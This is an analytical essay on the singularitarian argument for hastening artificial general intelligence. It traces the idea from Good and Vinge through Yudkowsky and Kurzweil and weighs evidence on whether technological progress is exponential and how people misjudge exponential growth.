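# The singularitarian case for accelerating artificial general intelligence

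## Who were the singularitarians, and what did they want to speed up?

Singularitarianism is the view that people should use technology to create intelligence greater than their own. It took shape in the 1990s on internet mailing lists, where a small group of enthusiasts discussed life extension, computing and the long-term future. Many early adherents wanted this intelligence as soon as possible, unlike people who merely expect machines to become very capable.

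Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence, or the change it drives, makes history unpredictable to unaided humans. Authors differ on whether the intelligence or the change defines it.

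### Good and Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, made an early form of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby by spending many times as much money, and the baby Newton by spending slightly more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

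Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion".

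In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out its opening sentence about survival and the condition at its end. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On Barrat's reading, Good thought that the nuclear arms race, war and pollution had grown too complex for human minds, so that only better thinking could save people. Good therefore had a reason to hurry, but he also worried about control.

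The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event the name that stuck. Speaking at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, become a single superhuman mind
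- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge thought enhancing human minds would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but ended up unsure. Based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

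He also had an argument for why things would then move so quickly. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would pull ahead of humans as humans pulled ahead of animals. Vinge did not call for hastening these events. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and admitted that he would sometimes rather they were a thousand years away than twenty.

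### From a mailing list to a programme

The people who turned the forecast into a goal met through the extropian movement. According to *The Subculture*, a history of the group, Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and it produced a newsletter, organised conferences and hosted an email list. In a comment published by Roots of Progress, one founder recalled that two graduate students had started it with no money. The extropians were libertarians and transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the members.

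Eliezer Yudkowsky was seventeen when he posted there in November 1996. Some months earlier he had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read the passage about a singularity in human history. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message to the list, he remembered thinking that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page, "Staring Into The Singularity", meant to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be and how futile it was to discuss life after their arrival. The page also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

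Three days later, a reader named Tim Freeman objected that the goal should be to reach the Singularity with the highest possible probability. He argued that any suffering in the meantime was small compared with what people would lose if it never came. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, answered that the quickest path is also the most probable one, because the world might not last long enough for a slower path. He claimed to be more certain that the superintelligences would treat people well than that the sun would rise the next day.

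Speed can matter because people die during the wait, or because waiting lowers the chance of ever reaching the Singularity. Freeman had set the first reason aside, and Yudkowsky's reply relied entirely on the second. The two reasons need different evidence, although singularitarians have often offered them together.

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian", according to *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky later founded. An early definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) found this too passive and redefined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that using technology to create a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, and who works to that end.

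Four of the principles define the word, and Yudkowsky presented the rest as descriptions of what most members thought.

1. Singularity. The goal is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, although members may disagree about how strange the result will be.
2. Activism. A Singularitarian acts to make the event more likely. Yudkowsky even put rough numbers on it: helping when a chance turns up earns 25%, looking for chances 50%, and full-scale planning 80%.
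3. Ultratechnology. The Singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology. In Yudkowsky's comparison, pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. A member could privately expect the Singularity to trigger the Apocalypse, so long as the belief stayed out of the engineering.
4. Globalism. A Singularitarian wants the event for humanity as a whole. Someone who hopes to be the first person uploaded (copied from a brain into a computer that then runs the copy) and to leave everyone else behind does not qualify.

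Globalism rules out a private Singularity, but it doesn't require altruism or optimism. Yudkowsky allowed that a member might expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things, provided that the member expected to die too.

On the same day, 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) to go with the definition. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning a description of how to change the future rather than a projection of it. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He chose these dates as a deadline for getting AI before more destructive technologies arrived, and did not think they were the most likely ones.

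The plan called for a nonprofit organisation. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the official purpose of creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its own account of its history, MIRI says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have worked out how to make such systems safe.

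Kurzweil brought the word "singularitarian" to a much wider public and gave it a looser meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He traces it to his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. He expects the Singularity to complete a merger of human thinking with machines. For Kurzweil, a singularitarian is someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. Such a person need not do anything to bring it about, so many of Kurzweil's singularitarians would not meet Yudkowsky's definition.

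### Three schools, three reasons for haste

Members' different pictures of the Singularity matter a good deal to the question of haste, although Yudkowsky thought in 2000 that they should have little effect on what members did. He described these pictures in a post for MIRI (2007), dividing talk of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

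The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up while people keep expecting the pace they grew up with. In its strong form, it claims that progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when AI will arrive. This is a better reason to prepare for AI than to hurry it. If progress is that smooth, particular people have hardly affected its pace so far, and one more laboratory will hardly affect it either. To argue for haste, its advocates have to add that getting AI a year earlier would be worth a lot, for instance because new medicine could then save people who would otherwise die before it arrived.

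Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, which holds that human brains have produced all progress so far and that technology that improves on them will make a future different in kind. According to the school's strong claim, nobody can predict that future at all. You would have to play as well as a chess computer to know where it will move, and the same goes for predicting a superhuman mind. The case for haste then has to rest on what is wrong with the present. Yudkowsky argued this way on his 1996 page, where he treated life after the Singularity as beyond discussion and urged speed. But if nobody can foresee the benefits, nobody can rule out a disaster either. Yudkowsky was also very confident that the superintelligences would be kind, a prediction that is inconsistent with the strong claim.

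The intelligence explosion school builds on Good's loop, in which intelligence produces technology that in turn improves intelligence. Yudkowsky's strong version compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to *k* others on average, a single improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. This sum is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and in both cases progress then stalls. The sum grows without limit only if *k* reaches 1, and even then physical limits would eventually stop the growth. Good's argument gives a reason to think that *k* is above zero, but it does not show that *k* is above 1.

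If the strong version is right, though, it gives activists more to do than the other schools can. One project could start the process, so bringing it forward by a year would bring forward everything that follows. For the same reason, the design of the first machine would matter enormously, which is an argument for care as well as speed.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, long after machines have overtaken people, contradicts the strong event horizon claim that such predictions are impossible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress would by then be much faster than the old trend. An advocate of acceleration therefore cannot consistently combine the strongest claims of every school.

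### If it is coming anyway, why hurry?

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. If he was right, it is unclear why an activist should spend a lifetime on something that will happen anyway.

One answer is that "inevitable" usually means inevitable at some time. Vinge's forecast covered a twenty-five-year period, and effort could determine when in that period the event happens. The forecast also assumes that people will make this effort, so it gives them no reason to stop. Vinge offered a different answer. He called people "the initiators" and wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with small things, so people can set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others. He conceded that it may not be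 clear which nudge is right.

Yudkowsky answered most directly, by denying that the Singularity is inevitable. In the *Principles* he classed it as a natural event, which happens because people make it happen, rather than destiny, which arrives whatever they do. In the *Plan* he wrote that the way it could fail was for a catastrophe to destroy all intelligent life in the Solar System first.

Each answer makes effort worthwhile, but only the first and last concern speed, and both raise a difficulty. If others would build the machine anyway, an activist who gets it built sooner can take credit only for the time gained, not for everything the machine later does. If catastrophe might come first, the activist has to show that hurrying lowers the total risk, since a machine built in a hurry may also be dangerous.

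A forecast of acceleration is therefore different from a recommendation to accelerate, and people can hold either without the other. Good's later views are an example. In a biographical note from 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in that opening sentence should be "extinction". He still expected the machines to come, because he thought international competition would make them impossible to prevent, but he no longer had his original reason for wanting them early.

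### The case in plain words

A singularitarian needs several more premises to get from the forecast to the recommendation. No single author states all of them in this form, and many singularitarians would reject one or two. Most of the premises, if true, show only that advanced AI would be good to have one day. The case for having it soon depends mainly on the fifth and sixth. Each premise is followed by a question that tests it.

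1. Technology improves exponentially, so machines more intelligent than people could arrive within decades. *Is technological progress exponential?*
2. Most people do not see this coming, because they expect the future to change at the pace of the recent past. Their doubts are therefore weak evidence against it. *Can people reason about exponential growth?*
3. The limits of human brains hold back the solution of important problems, and greater intelligence would remove the obstacle. *Is human intelligence what holds progress back?*
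4. Those problems include ageing and most causes of death. *Could AI put an end to ageing and death?*
5. People who die during a delay lose what AI would have given them, and this loss is large enough to justify the risks of hurrying. *Do deaths during delay justify haste?*
6. Delay is dangerous in itself, because something else could ruin the world first. *Is it safer to build superintelligence sooner?*
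7. People need not fall behind the machines, because they can join their minds to them. *Can people keep pace with AI by merging with it?*
8. Someone who does so is still the same person afterwards, and so is alive to enjoy the result. *Would a person survive merging or uploading?*
9. Therefore people should build AGI, and the superintelligence that would follow it, as soon as they can. *Which parts of the case for acceleration hold up?*

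## Is technological progress exponential?

The first premise in the case for accelerating artificial general intelligence is that technology grows exponentially. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, while linear growth adds the same amount. The difference is small at first, but something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty.

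### How the law of accelerating returns works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) made the best-known case for exponential progress. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues in four steps.

1. Each stage of evolution produces the tools for the next stage. Engineers, for example, design new chips with software that runs on the old ones.
2. Better tools bring better results, so the speed, power and cost-effectiveness of a technology grow exponentially.
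3. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it. This adds a second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself grows.
4. Any single method eventually runs out. Its progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens. A new method then takes over, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift, and overall growth continues.

Kurzweil needed the fourth step to answer critics, who had long pointed out that exponential growth uses up its resources. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they run short of food. He replied that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and the variety of its surroundings, both of which are nearly unlimited. Matter and energy do set a limit, but he did not expect anyone to come near it this century.

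His main example is computing. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth computing paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers to show that growth had continued through all five computing technologies. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth.

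He also offered a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well, at some rate *g*, so that d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*gt*)*W*. The solution is now a true double exponential, in which the logarithm of *W* itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. It has *t*² in the exponent, which gives a growth rate that rises in a straight line.)

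Kurzweil's conclusion follows from his assumptions. The important one is that doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which engineers gain knowledge, however much they already know. He does not allow for the possibility that the easy discoveries come first.

### What is a "year of progress"?

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He derives this from an estimate that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He also says the first 25 years will bring a century of progress.

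Both figures come from applying the rate of progress at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then counts as 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the third as 80. Ten such decades add up to 20,460 years. The first 25 years include only half of the third decade, so they add up to 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years.

But this method overestimates the total because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total after *T* years is (10/ln 2)(2^(*T*/10) − 1). This gives about 14,800 years of progress after 100 years, and 100 years of progress after almost 30 years.

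| Rate used for each decade | Progress in the 21st century | Time needed for 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rate (Kurzweil) | 20,460 years | 25 years |
| Smoothly rising rate | about 14,800 years | about 30 years |
| Opening rate | 10,230 years | about 34 years |

The error is not serious, because any of these totals would make the century extraordinary, and every method gives it 1,024 times as much progress as the previous century.

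More confusion has come from Kurzweil's statement in the book that people will make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book on human enhancement, Bess takes the shrinking intervals literally and finds that they soon lead to absurdity. If each interval were half as long as the last, 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to only 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. A rate that doubles every decade instead gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep shrinking but have no finite sum. Bess's objection therefore refutes a careless reading of the law but not the law itself.

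The harder problem is choosing a unit of progress. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every year. If a year of progress means the amount engineers added in 2000, the century will hold around 2^100 such years, a number with 31 digits. If it means one doubling, the same century, with the same machines, will hold exactly 100. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 lies between these because he counts paradigm shifts, and nobody has a standard way to decide what counts as one or how much progress each represents.

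The choice of how to measure progress matters to anyone who wants to accelerate AI for its benefits. Patients care about how many diseases medicine can cure, and a thousandfold improvement in chips may bring a thousand times as many cures or only three more cures.

### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration outside computing is charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, he plots the time until the next one against how long ago it happened. The events from fifteen lists, drawn from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, all fall near the same straight line on logarithmic scales. He concludes that the acceleration does not depend on who picks the events.

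The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected most of those lists, disagreed. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explained that only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil had then added the average of thirteen of the lists as though it were a fifteenth source.

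The charts could also show acceleration even if important events had happened at a steady rate. The gap between a past event and the next one on the list can't be longer than the time since the first event, so an event from a century ago must have a gap of no more than a hundred years, while one from a billion years ago can have a gap of hundreds of millions. People also remember recent events in more detail.

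Modis's larger objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth follows the logistic function, *X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *a* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Early on, this S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When growth reaches a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 11% at *p* = 0.1 and 100% at *p* = 0.5.

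Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks that new technologies will keep replacing those that flatten. Modis (2012) answers in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that such a chain of small S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve, which flattens too. He is probably right that there is a ceiling. The dispute is about how far away it is, and early data cannot settle that, because curves with very different ceilings look the same at first.

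Modis tried to locate the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth starts to look explosive. In world population, American oil production and Moore's law, he placed the knee at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. Since Kurzweil says that technology is at its knee now, Modis concluded that less than a hundredfold increase remains. This argument is weak because the knee's apparent position depends on the scale of the graph, so it cannot reveal a physical limit. Modis himself points out this dependence and notes that an exponential has no knee.

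Modis's forecast for chips also turned out too low. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to rise by a factor of less than eight before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about thirty times as many. Doubling every two years would have produced about 140 billion, so growth had slowed, though far less than he predicted.

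Modis has done better at forecasting milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reviewed his forecasts from twenty years earlier. An exponential trend had implied new milestones of the highest importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI, big data and social media together as a milestone dated 2023, and expects another cluster around 2050.

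The last five gaps between milestones on this newer list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis treats all his milestones as equally important, so they can be used to test Kurzweil's rate. If the speed of progress had doubled every decade, and the progress made from 1949 to 1995 amounted to one milestone, six more should have arrived by 2023, but Modis counts one.

An admirer of Kurzweil could fill the gap with smartphones, gene editing and mRNA vaccines, and nobody could prove that these are too minor to count. Modis's evidence for a coming decline is no firmer. The curve he fitted to the first thirteen milestones peaks after the thirteenth, so the whole decline is an extrapolation.

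### Has innovation already peaked?

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, went further than Modis in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873, and American patents per head peaked in 1916. He estimated that humanity had already reached 85% of economically feasible technology, and projected that by 2024 innovation per head would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

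Most of this decline comes from dividing by population. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but says that population grew faster. In the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation*, Adler (2005) gives Huebner's figure for the time as seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. That is more than forty a year in a world of about six billion people, compared with about four in 1600, when the population was roughly half a billion. Huebner's numbers suggest that the average person contributes less than before, which is compatible with faster progress overall.

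Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used an arbitrary list of events. The criticism is fair, since Huebner's source includes 37 events involving space shuttle missions and can hardly include recent inventions whose importance nobody has noticed yet. But it applies equally to Kurzweil's own charts. Patents are no better a measure. The AI researcher François Chollet points out in *The Singularity is not coming* that patent counts reflect how many people work in a field more than how fast it advances.

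The most useful suggestion in Adler's article came from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who proposed tracking particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that some of these have improved exponentially and others have not. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than in the 1960s. Kurzweil claims that his law covers all technology, but his best measurements come from computing, communications and DNA sequencing.

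### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines how much research effort it takes to sustain exponential growth, by comparing the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Chip density had kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had also risen, and growth per researcher had fallen, across a range of industries, products and firms. According to Nintil, a blog on science and progress, a 2020 follow-up found the same pattern outside the United States.

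The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity for semiconductors is falling by 6.8% a year. At that pace it halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort every decade to keep growth constant.

Kurzweil's model can be written as d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*^φ, where *W* is knowledge and *N* is research effort. He in effect sets φ to 1, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to existing knowledge for a given research effort. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still speed up new ones, but each further percentage gain takes more work. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, compounded continuously, while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, which implies a φ of about 0.8, below Kurzweil's value.

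A φ of 0.8 is close to 1, but the difference changes the outcome. Rising effort would make the growth rate keep increasing if φ were 1, but at 0.8 it produces only steady exponential growth. If effort stopped rising, chip density would grow roughly as the fifth power of time, which is fast at first but falls further and further behind any exponential. Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would put more resources into computing, but he expected those resources to speed up the growth rate, and the chip industry needed them just to keep it steady.

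A *Must-Read* commentary from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth questions whether this should surprise anyone. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one did. Each researcher has become almost two million times more productive if progress is measured in transistors added, but 18 times less productive if it is measured in doublings. The economists did establish that exponential growth in chips has depended on growing effort. It will slow when the supply of researchers and money stops growing, unless AI can do the research.

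### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to Kurzweil's timetable. They accepted that computers would become faster but argued that software would hold AI back, because people would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought before they could write a program with human-level intelligence. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows such understanding, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to expand their theories. Breakthroughs also come at irregular times, they argued, so a curve cannot predict when they will happen.

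Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book and had cited only his 2001 essay. In the book, he had argued that the design of intelligence is compact. The genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans, for instance, is only a few hundred thousand bytes of information. If so little code separates the two brains, scientists may not need a separate theory for every circuit.

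Neuroscientists still lack a deep account of human thought, much as Allen and Greaves predicted. AI advanced anyway, in a way neither side expected, because engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how thinking works. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary of the argument, lists building something equivalent to a brain from scratch as one possible route to human-level software. Progress came by that route, and the brain's complexity did little to slow it.

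Kurzweil can claim part of the credit. In 2001 he described training large neural networks to read and to model the knowledge in written documents, which he expected computers to do by the second decade of the century. But he thought copying the design of the brain was the more compelling approach.

### Would the economy show it?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity in economic statistics. He considered two ways fast progress in computing could speed up the whole economy.

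Economic growth is roughly the average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending. If information products take 5% of spending and improve by 30% a year, while everything else improves by 1%, the average is about 2.5%. If people respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their money on it, the average climbs towards 30%. If that share instead falls to 2%, the average drops to 1.6%, even if computers keep improving at the same rate. Slow sectors such as housing and care then hold back growth.

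Growth could also accelerate through production. If machines can easily replace workers, companies can keep expanding output by adding machines. A rising share of national income should then go to the owners of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found some rise in capital's share but no acceleration in productivity, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

His data come from before the current AI boom, so they cannot rule out a change since. But over the decades they cover, computing power per dollar rose many thousandfold while the economies that bought those computers kept growing at about their old pace. An exponential trend in one technology does not guarantee a similar trend in human welfare.

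### Computing since 2001

Kurzweil published a formula for the growth of computing, so anyone can check whether that growth was double exponential. He fitted a curve to data on 49 machines, in which the calculations per second that $1,000 buys equal 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000, and under eleven months by 2026.

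Computing performance per dollar is still growing exponentially, but its doubling time has become longer, reversing the acceleration that Kurzweil saw in the twentieth century. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips was improving by about 30% a year, or doubling about every two and a half years.

His forecasts for particular years were accordingly too early. He put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010, but they took about three years longer. He expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity around 2023. In that year Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card sold for $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 money, and could do about 6.6 × 10^14 simple low-precision operations per second, a thirtieth of his figure. At the current pace, the gap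 will take about thirteen years to close.

The computing power that companies use to train their best AI models has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimated that it had risen four- to fivefold every year since 2010. By its figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the growth in training compute. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year and the compute used in training runs grows at least fourfold, the remaining factor of three or more must come mostly from larger budgets. This fits Kurzweil's third step, in which success attracts resources. But budgets cannot grow this fast for long. Even if spending only doubled each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100 billion in ten years.

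### Kurzweil's record and the date of 2029

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, for a score of 86%.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they can hardly fail, and that the clearest successes are often unoriginal. One example is a forecast that computers would disappear by 2010, which is false unless it means only that devices would become smaller and more popular. When the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2019, they found more than half of them false. This is a worse score than for 2009, as the computing figures would lead one to expect, because a forecaster who overestimates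 the rate of change should make larger errors further into the future.

Kurzweil's most famous forecast may prove more accurate. He has long predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Many experts found this absurd in 2005. In late 2026, AI systems solve open problems in mathematics and write large amounts of software, though they still fall short of AGI. With three years to go, 2029 is a serious possibility, and if the forecast is wrong, it might be off by years rather than decades.

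This does not prove the law. Kurzweil reached his date by expecting cheap computers to match the brain and scientists to copy its design, but computers are well behind his schedule and scientists have not copied the brain. AI came this far because companies found a training method that improves with scale and then spent vastly more on it than the $1,000 for which he expected computing to match the brain.

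## Can people reason about exponential growth?

Singularitarians believe that machines more intelligent than people could arrive within decades, so they have to explain why so many informed people doubt it. Kurzweil blames the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that the future will keep changing at the pace people have recently lived through. He argues that people make this mistake because any short piece of an exponential curve looks almost straight.

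A quantity that doubles every ten years grows by about 7.2% a year. A forecaster who instead adds the first year's increase every year is wrong by only half a percent after two years. After fifty years, the quantity is 32 times its starting value, but the forecaster expects 4.6 times. Kurzweil said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that people, including "some very thoughtful observers", readily agree that technological change is accelerating but fail to allow for it when they think about the future.

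Kurzweil illustrates the mistake with an old story in which an emperor offers the inventor of chess a reward. The inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on, and the emperor agrees. The first 32 squares require about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field. The whole board requires about 18 quintillion, and by Kurzweil's estimate the fields to grow them would cover twice the surface of the Earth. In 2001, Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance since the Second World War, which put computing at the start of the second half of the board.

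Singularitarians can discount sceptics' forecasts as products of the linear view, without answering each one. Kurzweil described a panel at which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that this was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that acceleration would cut it to 25 calendar years.

The same reply would shorten a forecast of a thousand years to about sixty. It is valid only if the sceptic assumed constant progress, and Kurzweil gave no evidence that the laureate had. A scientist could allow for better tools and still think the problem would take a century. Kurzweil told this story in January 2001, so his 25 years ended in early 2026, and nobody has built self-replicating nanomachines.

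### Guessing the next number

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first well-known experiment on the subject in 1975. They showed people short series of exponentially rising numbers and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the answers were less than half the correct value, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it.

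*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, describes an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. If this growth continues, the index will reach 22,026 in 1980, which most readers find hard to believe.

Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the errors in a formula, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write as

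*b*(*t*) = *ακ*(1 + *ρ*)^(*βt*)

Here *κ* is the starting value, *ρ* is the growth rate per period, *t* is the number of periods and *b*(*t*) is the value the person expects. The important term is *β*, the share of the exponent the person takes into account. The term *α* allows for people who sense that their guess is too low and raise it. Someone with *α* and *β* both equal to 1 makes no error.

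Suppose a quantity grows by 30% per period. After ten periods it is 13.8 times as large, but someone with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 expects it to be only 3.7 times as large. After twenty periods the true figure is 190 and the expected one is 13.8, so the error grows exponentially too. This person expects the quantity to take twenty periods to reach a level that it will reach in ten.

The people in the 1975 experiment did much worse than this. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, *β* was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. With *α* = 1, a *β* of 0.2 turns the correct answer of 22,026 into 403, which is less than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly rise of 93 five more times. A longer series didn't help in a later experiment, described in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. This result supports Kurzweil's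 complaint that people who have lived through decades of acceleration still fail to expect more of it.

People do much better when the numbers fall. Population growth, for example, can also appear as a decline in land per person. When Timmers and Wagenaar asked students in Utrecht to continue falling series, the best quarter gave correct answers, and the median *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The students correctly multiplied by a constant factor, but chose one too close to 1. A straight line through a steeply falling series soon drops below zero, so "linear" is only a rough description of their mistake.

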